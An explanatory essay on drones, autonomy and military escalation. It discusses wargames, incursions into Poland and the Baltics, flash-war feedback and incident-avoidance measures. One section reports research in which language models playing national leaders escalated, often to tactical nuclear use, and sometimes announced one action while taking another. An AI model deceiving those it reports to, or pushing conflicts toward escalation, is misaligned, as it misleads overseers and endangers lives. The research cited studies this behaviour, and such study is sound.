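Suppose a president wants to watch a disputed coast but won't risk a pilot's life. A drone carries no pilot, so the president approves one flight and later a hundred. Eventually a rival shoots one down, and the president has to respond. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites research in which US presidents, security officials and the American public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Some scholars also argue that cheap drones make it easier to reopen frozen conflicts.

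Drone flights lead to a wider war only if they add to the number of risky missions instead of replacing crewed ones, and if someone answers an incident with force. Leaders can still prevent this when they decide whether to approve the flights or how to respond to an incident, and they usually have hours or days to think.

Once a battle has begun, a drone that searches a building adds little to the risk of a wider conflict. Before any fighting, though, having such a drone could lead a government to order a cross-border raid that it would have rejected if soldiers had to enter the compound without knowing what was inside.

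### How governments respond to losing a drone

The main argument that drones reduce escalation is that a government can more easily hold back when it has lost only a machine. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested this with seven teams made up of 28 players with military experience. Each team acted as a US planning staff and had 30 minutes to advise a commander. In the scenario, a fictional country had shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four randomly chosen teams were told that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three were told that it was a crewed aircraft and that the four people on board were lost.

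All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike. None of the four teams that lost a drone did, but they still wanted to respond because they worried that ignoring the loss would invite more attacks. They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force.

The pattern is unlikely to be luck, even with only seven games. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that all three would be given the crewed scenario is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. The size of the effect is much less certain. Even if 53 per cent of teams would recommend strikes after losing a drone, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that all four teams given that scenario would decline.

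Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who picked one of five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. However, all the officers were American, and elected leaders may give more weight to public anger. The wargame teams also responded to a script, so no opponent could react to their plans.

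Two incidents from 2015 fit these results. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a US Navy surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while the United States said it had been over international waters. President Trump prepared strikes on three sites, then called them off. He wrote the next day that a general had estimated the strikes would kill 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the lack of a crew kept the incident from starting a broader war.

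That is probably right, since Trump gave it as a reason. But the incident is not entirely reassuring, because by his account the strikes were ten minutes away even though the United States had lost only a drone.

Mild responses can also make drones a more tempting target. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were readier to shoot at a rival's drones than at its crewed aircraft. Whether drones make war less likely overall therefore depends on three numbers:

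strikes per year = flights × chance of loss per flight × chance that a loss leads to strikes

The figures in this example are invented:

| | Flights a year | Chance of loss | Chance that a loss leads to strikes | Strikes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 20 | 1% | 50% | 0.1 |
| Drones replacing them | 20 | 5% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Many more drone flights | 400 | 5% | 1% | 0.2 |

Drones cut the risk of strikes to a tenth if they only replace the crewed flights. If they make 20 times as many flights, they double the risk, even though each loss is far less likely to lead to strikes. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could bring harsher responses, especially from a country with few drones to spare. Over time, this would raise the chance that losing a drone leads to strikes.

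### A drone crosses a border by mistake

A drone that flies 200 kilometres with a heading error of 5 degrees ends up about 17 kilometres off its route. If a border is closer than that, the drone may cross it without its own map showing the crossing. The country on the other side then has to decide whether the drone is lost, spying or attacking. A recognition error can have a similar result, for example if a drone attacks a neutral country's vehicle.

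A drone's act can lead to a wider war only if the affected country judges it deliberate, or decides that intent no longer matters, and then does more than shoot the drone down. People normally decide both how to interpret the act and how to respond.

The largest test so far came on the night of 9 September 2025, when Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Poland initially counted 19 breaches of its airspace. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reports that there were 21 drones and that Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three of them. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, it was the first time a NATO country had fired shots since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

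The two sides disagreed about why the drones entered Polish airspace. Polish and NATO air forces judged that the drones had not veered off course (Sikorski, 2025, *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*). Russia said it had not planned to attack targets in Poland. The Belarusian chief of staff said that jamming had thrown the drones off course and that Belarus had warned Poland and Lithuania (Michigan Public, 2025).

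PCh24.pl's *Zeszłoroczny atak dronów niewyjaśniony. Prokuratura umorzyła śledztwo* (2026) reports that Polish military prosecutors closed their year-long investigation because they could not identify the people responsible, although they had found the drones' launch sites. Most of the drones were Gerbera decoys without warheads. *Polish SIM cards found inside Russian drones in Poland* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that some carried Polish SIM cards and that the number of drones counted had risen above 30.

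The SIM cards suggest that someone prepared the drones to use Polish phone networks, which makes a pure accident less likely. Jamming can push many identical drones off course at once, so the number of drones is weaker evidence against an accident than it seems. No public evidence shows that onboard software selected the route into Poland, so the case mainly shows how governments respond to a mass incursion.

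Poland responded with restraint. It shot down the drones it considered a direct threat and asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, but it did not attack the launch sites. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland was not on the brink of war, but that it was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War.

Critics think such restraint has encouraged Russia. Euronews' *NATO's deterrence 'weakened' by lack of response to Russian attacks* (2026) presents their argument. In the same month, Tusk said that intelligence pointed to a Russian plan for drone strikes on Poland and its allies. If the critics are right, a mild response to one incursion leads to more, and each could kill someone. But a strike on a launch site in Belarus or Russia could start the war that NATO wants to deter. Shooting down intruders over one's own territory is a reasonable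 middle course, as long as debris and missed shots don't kill people on the ground.

The incursions have continued. On 23 November 2026, a Russian reconnaissance drone entered eastern Poland. *Russian drone crossed into Poland deliberately, Zalewski says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that commanders authorised shooting it down but did not fire. Four days later, a drone briefly entered Latvia. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, which returned without identifying where the other drone had come from.

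Autonomy makes it harder to identify who sent a drone, because a drone that transmits nothing gives investigators no radio link to trace. They may have to wait for wreckage. Around the Baltic, where both Russian and Ukrainian drones fly, a government that retaliates before it has the wreckage could blame the wrong country.

### Software that reacts to software

Some researchers fear a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons on two sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes this as a standard argument that military AI will be destabilising. Those who make the argument compare it to the way trading programs can react to each other and make share prices collapse within minutes. A stock exchange can halt trading when that happens, but two opposing armies have no outside authority to stop their software.

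Suppose a drone mistakes a reflection for an attack and fires. The other side's software detects the shot and fires back, and the first side's software responds in turn. The result depends on r, the average number of shots the software fires for each one it detects. If r is 0.5, the exchange ends after about two shots in total, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If r is 2, each reply contains twice as many shots as the one before, and the tenth reply contains 1,024.

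Suppose two sides' drones answer each round of fire with twice as many shots, and each reply takes three seconds. If the exchange starts with a single shot, the tenth reply comes half a minute later and consists of 1,024 shots. A supervisor who needs 15 seconds to understand what is happening would step in after 63 shots. A better safeguard is a limit set beforehand. If each side's drones can fire only four shots before a person has to renew their permission, the exchange can't exceed eight shots unless someone renews it.

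This route requires that both sides let software fire at the other's forces without approval and that r is above 1. Both conditions are rare today, since most software in combat follows targets that an operator has picked. In the nearest precedent, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar in 2003 after it locked onto the aircraft. The pilot was responding to an automatic system on the same side, and the exchange went no further.

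The best-known test is a wargame that Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other, in a future where all of them had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, summarises the moves:

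1. A US cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision software, with little effect.
2. The United States and Japan held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China used one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, which sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
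5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.
6. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
7. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. In the foundation's account, two other causes stand out more. The Americans could not interpret a move that an AI had chosen, and China probably saw attacks on uncrewed craft as low-risk. Several of these moves could have been days or weeks apart, which would have given people time to stop.

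Players in Lin-Greenberg's games never used force after losing a drone, but in the fifth and sixth moves of RAND's game, players killed a submarine crew after losing a machine. That loss followed a blockade and the sinking of a ship, which suggests that players can stop holding back over lost machines as a crisis builds.

According to RAND's analysis, escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines take the physical risks, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. The drawback in the game was that the first arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves. RAND also found that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. These findings come from one game about naval forces, and neither RAND's summary nor the foundation's account identifies the players. The game is useful for identifying possible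 failures, but not for estimating how often they would occur.

### Why wargames played by language models say little about drones

In newer experiments, language models play the national leaders. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models, which have since been superseded, sometimes announced one action but chose another, and none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

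League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report that 95 per cent of Payne's games involved tactical nuclear weapons. In their own games, the AI players avoided war until the researchers told one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's models chose from a list. Their results don't show which difference mattered, but they do show that a game's design could produce escalation that looks like a trait of the model. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same nuclear decision in different languages to test whether the language also affects their choices.

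Researchers can learn very little about flight software from these language-model games. The program that flies a scout drone estimates positions, scores viewpoints and detects objects. It doesn't compare a blockade with a missile strike, and it has no instructions about national prestige. If it starts a crisis, the cause is likely to be a bad position estimate or a mistaken detection, which researchers can study directly in flight tests. The games are more relevant to software that advises commanders or turns their spoken orders into tasks for a swarm.

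Payne's game occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. A government whose drone has strayed is in the same position, because its rival can see what the drone did but not why.

### When scouting looks like preparation for an attack

Armies usually scout a place before they attack it, as the brigade at Fort Polk did. Defenders who see unfamiliar drones over their positions may therefore expect an assault and strike first. That fear could start a war only if scouting is a strong sign of attack and the defenders believe that waiting would be worse for them than striking early.

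Sighting a reconnaissance drone is a stronger sign of a coming attack if such drones rarely fly at other times. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 per cent, and drones fly before 90 per cent of attacks. If they also fly on 30 per cent of quiet days, a sighting raises the chance of an attack to only about 3 per cent. If they fly on just 3 per cent of quiet days, a sighting raises it to 23 per cent. Routine patrols are therefore less alarming than a sudden burst of flights, but they can hide preparations for an attack.

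Commanders can look for other evidence, such as fuel, ammunition and engineers moving forward, and their government can ask the other side for an explanation. In Poland, the drones' arrival just before Russia's Zapad military exercises added to the suspicion. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) notes that Russia had used the previous exercises to position forces for the invasion of Ukraine. Within hours, Poland called the incursion deliberate, but it did not treat the drones as the first stage of an invasion.

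Reconnaissance can also prevent wars. Lin-Greenberg describes the theory of "deterrence by detection", in which drones reveal an enemy's mobilisation early enough for the defender to prepare. An attacker who can't achieve surprise may then call off the attack. Drones can also calm defenders by showing them, for example, that a column of trucks has turned back. During a war, a recent reconnaissance flight could prevent mistakes such as the American strike on an Iranian girls' school, which reportedly resulted from outdated data.

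These benefits depend on accuracy. A drone makes matters worse if it reports an exercise as an invasion or its software detects tanks that aren't there. High-flying surveillance aircraft probably offer the best balance, because they can see large troop movements from outside the other country's airspace. Small drones over a defended building look much more like the start of an assault.

### Fielding drones early for fear of falling behind

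If one country learns or suspects that its rival is about to field autonomous drones, it may shorten its own tests to keep up, and the rival may see this and do the same. Both could then deploy software with faults that longer testing would have found, and a fault in one country's drones could cause an incident near the other's forces.

The early steps are already visible. The American order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days called for faster deployment, and CSIS researchers have argued that an army that waits will fall behind. There is much less evidence for the last step. Nobody has publicly traced an armed clash between states to a drone that its owner deployed too early. The reported failures of American drones mostly happened in tests and exercises, where they did not threaten a rival's forces.

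People can break this chain more easily than they can stop a fast exchange of fire, because every step before the incident takes months. An army can give a new drone to a few units far from a tense border, or fly it unarmed near the border. Neither measure requires the rival's cooperation. The difficulty is political, because officials who insist on more tests take the blame if the other side gets ahead.

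### Measures that could keep an incident small

Some safeguards work even if the rival doesn't know about them. Others work by reassuring the rival, and these are much more useful if the rival can check them.

| Measure | What the other side can check |
|---|---|
| Limits on area and time | Whether drones that its radar can see stay outside a line or leave on time |
| Return on loss of contact | Very little, apart from a demonstration with one software version |
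| Hotline warning | Whether a drone appears where and when the caller said |
| Agreement on incidents | Distances, overflights and other visible conduct |
| Marking for autonomy | That the marking is there, but not that it is true |

**Area and time limits** protect against several of the routes at once, because a drone that stays in its zone can't stray into another country. The software enforces the area limit by comparing the drone's estimated position with a map, so jamming can defeat the limit by shifting the estimate. If the position error could reach 17 kilometres, the zone's boundary needs to be at least that far from the border. A rival can't inspect the software, but it can watch on radar where the drones fly. This works better for larger drones, because small quadcopters are hard to detect.

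**Return on loss of contact.** RUSI considers it technically easy to make a group of drones return to their operator when they meet jamming. This is a sensible default near a border. But a drone that has lost both its radio link and its position may fly the wrong way, so it also needs a rule for landing or ending the flight safely. Rivals cannot reliably verify either rule, because an update could quickly change it.

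**Hotlines** have worked at least once in recent months. On 10 November 2026, Belarusian officials warned Lithuania at 22:47 that unidentified objects were heading its way, and a drone crossed the border at about 23:00, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets track drone across Lithuania but cannot shoot it down* (2026). Lithuania could partly check the warning because its own radar also detected objects. NATO jets still failed to shoot the drone down.

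Thirteen minutes is enough time to alert aircraft and consult a minister, but a hotline is far too slow for an exchange between machines. A caller can also falsely claim that a deliberate border crossing was an accident. A warning is more believable if it comes before the drone crosses the border and includes the drone's last known route.

Countries have long used **agreements on incidents** to keep ships and aircraft apart. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, banned their ships from simulating attacks on each other. Many existing rules don't fit drones. According to Breaking Defense, Tom Shugart, a former submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says these rules either require precautions such as human lookouts or cover only vessels and aircraft with crews. He ran a wargame to work out alternatives.

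CNAS (2024) argues that an agreement between the United States and China alone could be easier to reach than one among many countries, and that others might then follow it. The most useful rules would cover visible conduct, such as minimum distances and flights over bases, because a promise to keep human control would be harder to check. Governments should also tell the allies whose territory their drones cross, which is why Gallego asked the Pentagon whether it briefs host countries on autonomous weapons.

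Paint, lights or a radio signal could mark a drone as autonomous. On peacetime patrols at sea, this could keep a ship's crew from wasting time radioing an operator who isn't there. In combat, few armies would want to reveal their drones' positions, and showing that nobody is controlling a drone might invite attack. The marking could also be wrong, because the same aircraft can switch between human control and autonomy without any visible change. Players in a RAND wargame changed their autonomy settings to signal resolve, but a real opponent might never notice such a change.
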